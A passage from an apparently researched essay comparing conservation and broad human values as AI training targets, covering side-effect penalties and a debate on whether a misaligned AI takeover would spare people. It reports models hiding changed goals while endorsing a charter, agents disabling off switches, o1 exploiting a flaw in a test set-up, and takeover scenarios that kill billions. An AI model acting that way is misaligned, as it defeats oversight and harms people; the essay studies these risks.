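The last comparison gives the cleanest evidence about variety. The researchers left the users' requests unchanged but added descriptions of tools that the model never needed and made the system prompts more varied. Honeypot scores then improved slightly but significantly faster during reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and also found improvements outside the subjects they had trained on, though this too is a developer's account of its own work.

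The evidence is stronger for giving reasons than for keeping a target short. No comparison in the table varies the number of things a target protects, which is the variable that matters most for conservation.

### Whether the gains survive later training

Kutasov and colleagues compared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitutional documents. They found that those three kept their advantage through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents.

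OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a harder test. The researchers trained two copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems, one on documents in which the systems behaved well and the other on documents in which they behaved badly. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which argues that tendencies learned in pretraining may be hard to overwrite. The researchers then trained the models to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. Afterwards, the documents still had the expected effect on the models' answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. On agentic tests, the two copies and a model trained on neither set behaved about equally well on average. The documents were fictional scenarios and didn't explain a specification, so the result doesn't contradict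 Anthropic's, but it shows that training on documents about good conduct may not be enough.

The main experiment by Baines and colleagues tests what happens when later examples conflict with the documents. A model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It first reads documents about dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing out work fairly, then trains on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price favour the same crew. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, a model with 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time. That rate fell to 13% when the researchers changed 164 of the training examples (2%) to favour the lower price.

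A small share of informative examples overturned the intended goal here, although the same share had largely corrected a wrong goal in CoinRun. The documents acted as a default that a few clear examples could override. The model now chose the cheaper crew but still described and endorsed the charter in chat about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

The documents offered more protection in the test of agentic misalignment. After Qwen2.5 had been trained on them, further training on data with 2% contrary examples raised its rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model not trained on the documents. With 20% contrary examples, Qwen2.5's rate reached 67% despite the documents, about the same as before any of this training. Models trained on the documents still did better than those that weren't at every share of contrary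 examples tested.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but in none of the fine-tuning examples. Any rule about powers that a system doesn't have yet is in the same position. The large model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. In a related test with a different model, the charter documents made much less difference when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of example assignments. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still picked the cheaper crew.

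Most of these conditions had one training run, and the invented world is simple. Baines and colleagues add that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones.

### Training on a single concern

The experiment closest to testing a simple target concerns compassion for animals. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 2,500 documents that associate AI assistants with concern for animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions and answers. They then tested both models with 26 questions about subjects such as farming and wildlife management, and another language model marked the answers. Finally, they trained both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

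| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage was large at first but had almost disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison was uneven, since the documents supplied 27 times as many tokens about compassion. The second model's score rose while it trained on the unrelated examples, which suggests that the test partly measures skill at answering questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh list persistence among their contributions, but these figures give it little support.

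Transfer to other values was more encouraging. Compared with a model trained on documents about urban density, the animal model showed more compassion for people, although its documents never mentioned them. The difference remained after further fine-tuning. Answers to standard questions about seeking power did not change significantly. Training a model on one concern may therefore also instill related values, much as training on insecure code produced malice. This could make a simple target safer in practice than its wording suggests, but it also means developers can't assume they have trained only the concern they chose.

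The study covers written answers from one small model, and it concerns the welfare of individual animals rather than the survival of species. None of the experiments described so far trains a model to protect nature or compares a single concern with broad human values under a power shift.

### How to compare the two targets directly

A direct comparison could use a simulated version of the river valley. Researchers would train copies of the same open model either to keep native species from being lost or to manage the valley as its residents would want on reflection. Each target would have three alternative specifications, one bare, one with reasons, and one with detailed rules but no reasons, with the last two the same length. Each copy would train either on situations involving one dam or on many kinds of work, such as forestry, fishing quotas and road building, and would have only small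 powers in both cases. Five training runs for each of the 12 combinations, to allow for chance, would require 60 models.

The researchers would train all the models on the same forecasts, with equal numbers of ratings. They would have to fix the share of forecasts on which the two targets disagree, because a few such examples can determine what a model learns. They would also check that the models follow their own targets about equally well before the shift. If one target took more ratings to learn, they should report that as a separate finding from how well the target survives.

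The test would separate new powers from new inputs. One set of scenarios would add a fish disease and keep the limit of 5% a day. Another would keep the familiar weather and fish, but let the model control every dam, cut off farms and buy out villages. Let $F$ be the share of decisions that violate the target a model was trained on. The difference between the two targets is then

$$D = \big(F_{\text{cons}}^{\text{after}} - F_{\text{cons}}^{\text{before}}\big) - \big(F_{\text{broad}}^{\text{after}} - F_{\text{broad}}^{\text{before}}\big)$$

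Suppose that violations rise from 4% to 10% for conservation and from 5% to 20% for the broad target. $D$ is then −9 percentage points, so conservation survived the new powers better. But a model could achieve this by forcing everyone out of a village to protect the fish. Residents should therefore also judge the outcomes of both kinds of model by their own standards. If they found 40% of the conservation models' decisions unacceptable and only 25% of the others', the simple target would have served them worse despite surviving better.

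Residents will probably disagree with one another more than ecologists do about fish numbers, which could make the broad target look less stable than it is. Having several people judge each decision would show how much of the difference comes from the judges. The researchers should count attempted actions as well as completed ones, and repeat the test after training on 5,000 unrelated examples and again after training on data in which 2% of the examples contradict the target.

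A simulation offers only the options its designers thought of, and a capable model may recognise that the dams aren't real. Good behaviour in the simulation would therefore be weak evidence of how a system with real power would behave. Bad behaviour would be more informative, particularly if it appeared with the new tools but not with the fish disease.

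## Conservation as an objective

"Conservation" can mean several different targets, and they can lead to different decisions. Suppose the basin system is considering whether to remove an old dam. A system that protects species and ecosystems would remove it so that salmon could return. A system that keeps the valley close to its starting state would leave the dam alone, because removing it would drain the lake behind it. A system that keeps options open would have to weigh what people could no longer do, such as sail or store water for a drought, against what they could do with a free-flowing river. A system that preserves people's present values and institutions would leave the choice to the body that normally makes it, perhaps the valley's council, and help the residents debate it.

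### Caution is a different reason to hold back

A system might also leave the dam alone out of caution, because it can't predict what removing it would do. Caution depends on how uncertain the system is. If engineers had removed a hundred similar dams and recorded the results, a cautious system could go ahead, even though the lake would be gone for good. The same system might hesitate over an untried schedule of water releases that anyone could cancel the next day.

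Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal version of caution in 2020. Their agent considers many plausible models of the world, judges each plan by the model in which that plan turns out worst, and can hand the decision to a human mentor. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an unprecedented event. Such an agent doesn't aim to protect fish or lakes, so it could keep draining ponds if people had always drained them and its reward favoured it.

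Uncertainty also doesn't measure how hard a mistake would be to correct, which conservation is meant to capture. *CASEL* (2026), which proposes a check on agents' actions before they take effect, compares a search, which is easy to repeat, with an irreversible transfer. Each has a 20% chance of being wrong, so a check based only on uncertainty would treat them alike.

### Counting the states that become unreachable

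Researchers have mostly formalised conservation as a penalty for *side effects*, meaning changes that a task doesn't require. The agent's total reward at each step is

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed this measure:

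$$d(s;\, s') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; R(s'; z_i) - R(s; z_i)\big)$$

Here $R(x;y)$ is how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if the agent can never reach $y$. A discount can lower it for states that take many steps to reach. The measure averages the loss of reachability over all $N$ possible states, $z_1$ to $z_N$. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was no larger than the penalty for breaking one.

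A small example shows how the measure counts damage. Suppose we ignore the discount and the state of the valley records only which of three fish species are present, which gives eight possible states. While all three species survive, all eight states are reachable. If one dies out, four states become unreachable and the penalty is 0.5. Losing a second species raises it to 0.75, and losing the third raises it to 0.875. Each extinction therefore adds half as much as the one before. In a valley with 40 species, the tenth loss would add less than 0.001.

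Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. That could correct the problem, but the target would then contain a learned reward.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured what an action does to an agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, adds $n$ auxiliary reward functions to the task. In a later version, the agent's reward is

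$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the future reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The designers may not know the correct reward, but an action that makes it unattainable will usually damage many other goals too. For instance, paint spilled in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

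In the following example, a system has to supply a town with water. Its auxiliary goals are plentiful fish, a good harvest and stored water.

| Action | Task reward | Fish | Harvest | Stored water | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Pump from the river | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Flood the valley for a reservoir | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 6 |

Without a penalty, the system floods the valley. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$, flooding scores $10 - 6 = 4$ and pumping scores $6 - 1 = 5$, so the system pumps. It pumps for any weight between 0.8 and 6, floods the valley below that range, and does nothing above it.

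The penalty for flooding includes the gain in stored water. If only losses counted, the average change would be 4.33, flooding would score 5.67, and the system would choose it. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. When Krakovna and colleagues gave agents the chance to disable an off switch, agents penalised only for losses disabled it if the baseline was a world in which they had never acted, but agents penalised for any change did not. But a penalty on gains discourages improvements that people would welcome.

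### Which baseline to use

Both formulas fit on one line, but they depend on a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry person can't eat it |
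| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It saves a vase from breaking, collects the reward, then puts the vase back in danger |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It ignores damage that doing nothing would also cause |

When the starting state is the baseline, the agent has a reason to prevent natural change. It reduced its penalty by stopping someone from eating sushi, because eaten sushi can't be restored. A basin system with this baseline might hold a river in its old bed or stop trout from moving upstream as the water warms. Comparing the world with how it would have been if the system had done nothing avoids this problem, but requires the system to predict that alternative. This second baseline also counts anything the system didn't cause as natural, including the loss of a marsh that farmers are slowly draining. If people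 want the system to treat that loss differently, the target needs a rule about which human changes to accept, and that rule is hard to keep short.

The inaction baseline can also lead an agent to undo its own good effects. A system rewarded for curing a fish disease could collect the reward and then reintroduce the disease, because the fish would have died without its help. Stepwise inaction removes this incentive by penalising each action only once. This adds little to the formula, but the agent has to simulate what happens if it does nothing further, both with and without its latest action, because some damage appears only later. For example, a vase placed on a moving belt is intact until it falls off the end.

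With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both performed well in Krakovna and colleagues' sushi and vase tests, and in one where the agent could push a box irretrievably into a corner. Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five gridworlds. Only the full version of their own method, which planned ahead and penalised gains as well as losses, passed all five. The method used random auxiliary goals, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to do as well if it used the same baseline and also penalised gains.

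Under stepwise inaction, once a system has left a floodgate open and taken the penalty, the flood is part of what will happen anyway, so the penalty gives the system no reason to close the gate. The penalty also depends on how doing nothing is defined. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. For a dam, doing nothing might mean leaving the gates as they are during a storm. The engineers could instead define it as following the former operators' schedule, but the target would then have to include that schedule.

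With either of the inaction baselines, a side-effect penalty gives a system no reason to prevent harm it didn't cause. If a disease spreads down the river, a system with only such a penalty will let the fish die, and attainable utility preservation may penalise it for curing them. The starting-state baseline would give it a reason to save the fish, but also a reason to stop changes that nobody minds. The species target also gives it a reason to save the fish, but doesn't specify what it may sacrifice for them. Designers can reward the cure as a task, but to give the system a general duty to prevent harm, they would need to specify which losses matter and how much it may impose on other people to prevent them. That brings back much of the complexity a simple target was supposed to avoid.

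### Later tests in games and with language models

Gridworlds have few states, and most changes in them are easy to predict. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die by fixed rules and a small disturbance can spread. It described side effects as a large and unsolved problem.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a penalty called attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. The penalty used only one auxiliary reward, the output of a network that had learned to compress views of the game into a single number. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells and had no explicit reason to leave the green ones alone. On the easiest building task, its side-effect score was 28% of that of an agent without the penalty. The figure was 63% on a task with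 more green cells, 39% when new cells appeared at random, and about 75% on a task that involved removing cells.

A plain penalty for changing the starting grid prevented side effects better than the attainable utility penalty in two of the tasks where little changed by itself, though agents trained with it earned less reward. Where cells appeared at random, these agents usually earned no reward. Agents stopped moving when the attainable utility penalty was weighted too heavily. The main comparison tested agents in the levels they had trained on, so it is weak evidence about distribution shift. In a further experiment, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but the attainable utility penalty still reduced them when every level was new.

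*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied risky actions by language-model agents by evaluating models, although some systems block tool calls that are hard to reverse. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It counted a side effect whenever an agent changed something without the user's authorisation, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when asked to cancel one. Side effects occurred in 15.2% of runs, and more than half of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. The rate was 9.4% when the item to be changed stood alone and about 22% when it belonged to something larger, such as an email thread.

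This benchmark measures whether agents stay within their authority, which can differ from conservation. It counts adding an unrequested comment to a ticket as a side effect, but would not count permanently deleting an archive on request. The closest test of the older approach is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which replaced attainable utilities with other models' ratings. The method substantially reduced ethical violations by a language model playing a text-based game, in one setting without lowering the model's score. None of these studies gave an agent new powers after training.

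### What the present state reveals about people's wishes

A side-effect penalty treats the current state of the world as worth keeping, however it came about. But people have shaped much of the world to suit themselves, so its state is evidence of what they want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats that state as another kind of human feedback. If a robot finds an untrodden carpet beside a paved path, it can infer that people have avoided walking on the carpet.

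Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this into a method. A robot considers different reward functions that a person might have, with weights $\theta$, and calculates how likely each would have been to produce the state the robot finds, $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Each $\tau$ is a possible past, and the calculation assumes that the person usually acted in ways that earned high reward under their own reward function. The robot then chooses the reward weights that make the present state most likely.

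The same reasoning applies to an old wood beside the river. Suppose the chance of somebody felling it in each decade was 50% if the residents didn't care about it and 1% if they did. The probability that it survives five decades is then about 3% in the first case and 95% in the second, so its survival is evidence, by about 30 to 1, that the residents care about it.

In simulated rooms, Shah and colleagues' robot avoided a vase without being told to, and inferred from apples in a basket that somebody wanted apples picked. In another test, a toy train needed a new battery, which wasn't mentioned in the robot's task. The robot inferred that the person wanted the train to keep running and replaced the battery. The relative reachability method instead gave the robot a penalty for using up a battery. In another room, an agent with a simpler penalty on any change broke the train at once, because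 that kept it in the same place.

The method failed when the vase was far from any route the person would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not the person cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about its value and broke it. This is a serious limitation under a power shift, because the present state can't show whether people would want a system to do things they never could. For example, if the residents never had pumps that could reach the deep groundwater, its presence is no evidence that they value it.

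Shah and colleagues also assumed that the robot knew how the world works and which features of it might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) introduced a later method that learned to simulate backwards from the present state and performed fairly well on simulated robot tasks from a few examples. But the paper concludes that the state of the environment can't completely replace supervision by rewards. Such methods are better understood as another way to learn a broad value target than as a simple alternative to one.

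### Armstrong's proposal

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, objects that side-effect penalties are too "syntactic", because a mathematical distance from a baseline can't express that it is good for someone to eat the sushi they ordered and bad for a vase to break for no reason. In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, he proposes that a system observe many simulated worlds in which human-like agents are doing acceptably well, learn which features usually stay the same and which usually change, and then carry out its task without disrupting those patterns. For example, people usually eat sushi they have ordered and rarely put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts.

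Armstrong expects a system trained this way to be far too conservative. For example, a surgical AI might hurt its patients because people are usually in pain after an operation. The next stage would therefore make the system less conservative while keeping as much as possible of what it had learned about avoiding harmful side effects. The proposal is a research plan with no experimental results.

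The second stage is harder. Patients usually feel pain after surgery and usually keep both kidneys. A system has to learn to change the first pattern and preserve the second, and it can't tell which is which from how often each occurs. It needs people's judgements or some other knowledge of what they want. The first stage also offers little guidance about the basin, because no one has ever controlled all of its dams, farms and villages at once, so that situation has no typical outcomes.

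### Fish in tanks and councils without power

A system can meet a conservation target and still destroy what people hoped to conserve. For example, a system that controlled a whole river basin and had to keep the number of native fish steady could flood the valley and keep all of them alive in tanks.

Attainable utility preservation doesn't reliably prevent this. Suppose the tanks reduce the task reward for flooding from 10 to 9 but keep the value of the fish goal at 8. The average change falls from 6 to 3.67, so flooding now scores 5.33, more than the 5 for pumping. The engineers could add a fourth goal, fish breeding in a free-flowing river, worth 8 if the system does nothing, 7 if it pumps and 0 if it floods the valley. Flooding would then score 4.25, and the system would go back to pumping. But someone would have to anticipate the tanks before the system used them.

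Relative reachability would count the loss of the unflooded valley without anyone listing it. But if the states are detailed enough, it also counts every lost arrangement of pebbles, and unless people supply weights, those arrangements could outnumber everything people care about. For the species target, people could add "in the wild, in a living river". The phrase is short, and a language model can probably interpret it well enough for ordinary cases, but it would still allow new substitutes, such as an artificial stream with machines that remove weak fish.

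An institution can also survive without governing anything, as the valley's council would if it met every month but always did what the system recommended. The target would need to include people's ability to understand and overrule the system. It would also need to include their ability to change or abolish institutions they no longer want, because a system that had preserved every rule in the past would have kept many injustices in place. These additions are easy to state, but, as with corrigibility, raters would find it hard to judge whether a system satisfies them.

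### More power, smaller penalties

Reachability depends on what the agent can do, so a more capable system can treat more damage as temporary. Suppose a system has drained a lake, and reachability is discounted by a factor of 0.99 a month. If the system needs ten years to refill the lake, the reachability of the full lake falls from 1 to about 0.30. If a stronger system needs only one year, it falls to 0.89, a loss less than a sixth as large. Without a discount, reachability stays at 1 and neither system is penalized. The residents can't refill the lake themselves, so they depend on the system actually doing it.

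Attainable utility preservation has an advantage here because it penalises gains in ability, which gives an agent a reason not to seize control of another dam. But if the government hands over the dam, the agent would have it even if it did nothing, so the penalty applies only to what the agent does next. Moving a village would probably still incur a large penalty, provided some auxiliary goal depends on the village.

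A larger task reward can also outweigh a penalty that used to be sufficient. In the original water example, if the reward for flooding rises from 10 to 20, the system pumps only if the penalty weight exceeds 2.8. If the reward rises to 60, perhaps because the reservoir now supplies the whole region, the system doesn't pump at any weight. It floods the valley at weights below 10 and does nothing at weights above 10.

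A fixed limit would avoid this. If the engineers ruled out any action with an average change above 2, the system would pump no matter how valuable the reservoir became. But the same limit would stop it from building a reservoir in a drought that threatened the town, even if the residents had agreed to move. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about a rule that an agent must always be able to return to its starting state. An agent under that rule could never make an omelette, because breaking eggs can't be undone.

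## Whether an AI would preserve people as people preserve nature

Developers would have to choose a conservation target and train a system on it. Christiano thinks an AI system might spare people even if its developers failed to give it the values they intended. People care a little about cows and forests, although nobody designed them to, and an AI system could end up with a similarly small concern for people. He made this argument in 2023, in an exchange with Soares. It has four premises:

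1. Sparing people would cost a very powerful AI system perhaps a billionth to a trillionth of its resources.
2. People spend a far larger share than that on weak creatures and on nature.
3. Preferences are messy, so a mind can have many small concerns alongside its main goals.
4. Developers train AI systems to be kind to people and to imitate them.

A small concern for existing people could plausibly survive, and it might be enough to save them. Soares named this concern *pseudokindness* because he thought "kindness" carried too many associations. A pseudokind system gives some weight to the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. Christiano thinks the probability that an AI system would have this concern could be about 50%, or somewhat lower, but not close to zero. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, and say in the online *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that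 AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly.

### The price of sparing people

In 2024, Yudkowsky calculated how much energy a superintelligence would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would lose it less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is $77. Keeping people's bodies running takes even less energy. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Christiano expects delay to be the main drawback for the system. Building up its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he guesses that avoiding this would take about an extra month.

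Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence wouldn't spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. A billionaire can easily afford to give a stranger $77 but usually won't, and a superintelligence that doesn't care about people has no reason to give up any sunlight for them. Christiano can accept this, since his argument is about whether the system would care. Suppose it is willing to give up a share $w$ of its resources to keep people alive, and doing so takes a share $c$. It spares them if $w > c$. If $w$ is a millionth and $c$ is a billionth, the system is willing to give up a thousand times more than it needs to, but if $w$ is zero, it won't spare them however small $c$ is.

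Christiano thinks people's own $w$ for weak agents is well above a millionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people willingly spend more than that on many things of little use to them, including showing respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

But $c$ can be much larger than a billionth. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt discusses AI systems that are impatient or are racing one another. If a system values results 10% less for each year it has to wait, it loses about 0.9% of the value it hopes to achieve when it is delayed by a month. That is nearly 9,000 times the loss that a concern of one millionth would justify. In a race, even a few days' delay could decide which system gets most of the resources. Greenblatt adds that a system might never act on such a small priority, as often happens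 in human organisations.

A system that needed only a few gigawatts could leave people alone and still meet its goals. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at such a system, because they train AI to solve ever harder problems, which rewards persistence. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1. The program the model had to break into failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the test set-up, started the program itself and made it print the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but falls short of showing that a system would seek all of the Sun's energy.

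### How many people might die

Christiano's argument is not especially reassuring. He thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. In a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he lists three causes of death that he considers more likely than a system's complete indifference:

- AI systems at war with one another may have to grab resources or industrialise quickly to avoid losing. He considers this the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover.
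- A fairly weak system may kill many people while taking over, for example by carrying out threats, because it has no safer way to stop them from resisting.
- A system may want something that conflicts with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre, or may simply dislike people.

In a war or a difficult takeover, a system that cares about people a little could still kill them, because sparing them would mean giving up something it values more.

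Greenblatt's estimates are similar. He gives about an 85% chance that a system would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't protect them from industrial growth. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and suffices. The 85% includes cases where the system spares people as part of a bargain with other powerful beings. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from systems that want to kill people, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die on average. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are mainly useful for showing how the causes combine.

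One reader of Redwood Research's notes gave only about a 1% chance that training would leave a system with the concern for people needed to spare them. The reader argued that many things must go right for a system to care about people for their own sake, and that if developers had managed this, the system probably wouldn't have taken over. A takeover is evidence that training failed, but the system's concern could easily be too weak to prevent a takeover and still strong enough to keep people alive. Giving up power would mean losing nearly everything the system wanted, while sparing people might mean losing a billionth of it.

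### Granted wishes and young aliens

Soares accepts that if a system spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, people alive today might well have an enjoyable future. He doubts that it would find the right way. For example, it might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful people would make wishes that left them alive and well. A baby's preferences don't settle whether the system should let it grow up. People's stated preferences can also differ from the ones their choices reveal, and both can differ from what they would want after long reflection. Soares thinks that most ways of caring about preferences, if a system pursued them to extremes, would not keep people around.

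Soares also doubts that people are pseudokind themselves. Suppose humanity met a young alien civilisation and could fulfil its desires, leave it to mature, or teach it the meaning of friendship. Soares guesses that people would choose the last. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that also led the fish to eventually learn about friendship. So even if keeping people alive takes almost no resources, a system might prefer to use those resources on an improved version of them.

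Christiano replied that most people would consult the creatures they were trying to help. If the creatures hated the proposed help, people would try something else, and they would usually give weight to the creatures' independence. This doesn't require working out what the creatures would want after ideal reflection. He thinks some utilitarians might give help that the recipients consider as bad as murder, but that this would be unusual.

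Soares answered that he was more worried about creatures that endorse each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. The basin system could cause this by asking a village to vote each year on one more convenience, such as having the system manage the wells in the first year and the farms in the tenth. After 30 honest votes, nobody in the village would know how to grow food, an outcome the first voters would have refused.

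In this story, however, the villagers are still alive. The exchange made Soares think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and change them to suit itself rather than kill them. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as death. Greenblatt's estimates count a person as dead if a system changes them into someone extremely different without their informed consent.

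A system that left people alone would avoid both the wishes and the improvements. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov proposed strict non-intervention as a first approximation to pseudokindness, with a fixed allowance of resources for people to use as they like. But people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing them would be easier than guarding against this. One reply is that several AI guards for every person would use far less than a trillionth of the system's resources. If so, people could survive, but under permanent supervision.

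### Pandas, frogs and parasites

People protect endangered species even when those species are no use to them, so some hope that AI systems would protect humanity in the same way. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares object mainly that an AI system would probably have strange desires of its own and no wish to preserve nature. They add that even a humanlike wish to preserve nature might turn out badly for people, because human conservation is selective. People campaign for pandas, but few notice when the giant earwig or the gastric-brooding frog dies out, and some would gladly get rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

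Their other examples are parasites such as the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. With good enough technology, people might alter such insects to numb their hosts or lay their eggs in plants. An AI system might similarly find some human states of mind abhorrent and breed people without loneliness or without music.

These are illustrations, not data about conservation, and the parasites are a better example than the frog. People may neglect the frog because money and attention are limited, which would matter much less to a system that could save everyone for a billionth of its resources. Some people would alter the screwworm because they object to what it does, not to save money, and more resources would only make that easier. Unlike a screwworm, however, a person can object to being changed.

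The analogy is also weak because conservation mostly protects species and habitats, not individuals. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them. Horses as a species are in no danger. An AI system that preserved humanity in this sense might need to keep only a few thousand people.

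### Liking people or respecting what they want

Christiano distinguishes pseudokindness from a taste for having certain creatures around. Someone who only liked how cows look might replace them with more attractive cow-shaped objects, while someone who cared about the cows would try to find out what they wanted and avoid doing anything the cows would hate if they understood it.

Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in his account of niceness, which he describes as responding directly to the preferences of others. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, whatever one thinks of their way of life. A system that only wants the world to contain the best possible pattern has no such reason. Even if the pattern is happiness, existing people are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce it, so a powerful enough system would replace them. The two kinds of concern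 therefore lead to different decisions when people object to being replaced by something the system likes better.

Responsiveness is also an incomplete target. Carlsmith rejects the view that one should act only on other people's preferences, partly because it would give weight to what sadists want. He prefers to add boundaries, so that people decide what happens in their own lives and on their own property, within limits such as a ban on abusing children. Drawing these boundaries raises old disputes about ownership, taxation and parents' rights, which he says people have not settled. He also doesn't claim that many other kinds of minds would arrive at the same ethic. A system could also satisfy people's preferences by changing them. To prevent that, the target would have to refer to what people wanted before the system influenced them, which raises the same problem as choosing a baseline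 for a side-effect penalty.

Not killing people is an easier case, because almost everyone clearly wants to stay alive, and a system could recognise this without settling questions such as how to tax the rich. Soares's examples show that a slightly wrong version of pseudokindness could ruin people's lives, but they are weaker evidence that most versions would kill everyone.

### Whether human kindness is evidence

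Humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species, and they care a little about weaker creatures. One might object that humans picked out this trait because they have it, and that any species could likewise assume that other minds share its peculiarities. Christiano replies that every species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would want to know whether the AI would kill it. That answers the objection that humans chose the question to suit themselves, but they are still only one example.

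Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on a series of accidents. Christiano says Yudkowsky lists about ten, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand others. Whether a long list makes kindness rare depends on how the accidents combine. If kindness required ten independent accidents, each with a probability of 50%, only about one mind in 1,000 would have it. If, as Christiano thinks, each accident added a little kindness, most minds would have about five of them and almost all would have at least one. Nobody has measured how the accidents combine, although this could change the estimated share of kind minds by a factor of several hundred.

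Soares argued in an earlier essay that other traits could bring the benefits that kindness brought our ancestors. A reputation for honesty, for example, also wins allies. He also suggested that people feel for others because they model other minds with the same machinery they use for their own, which makes imagining someone else's pain unpleasant. An AI with a different architecture might predict pain accurately without feeling anything comparable. Christiano answers that AI can become kind in other ways. Language models learn from text by people who are often kind, and developers then reward them for behaving kindly. But rewarded behaviour can come from other motives, as the agent that ran past the coin showed.

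The argument from messy preferences also assumes that the preferences are independent. If a system has 100 preferences and each independently has a 1% chance of giving weight to existing people, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If they all arise from the same training and tend to go wrong together, the chance could be close to 1%. Messiness also makes unwelcome preferences more likely, such as a small taste for exercising power over people. Christiano accepts that an AI system might have such preferences, and disputes only the confident claim that it wouldn't care about people either way.

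### Kindness in systems that keep improving

Christiano finds one argument against his own view compelling. Evolution shaped human motives when people's ancestors were much less intelligent, and it has had little time to adjust those motives since. He thinks that with more time, it would eventually have made people less kind. But developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable, so a clever system might learn to drop any kindness that gets in its way.

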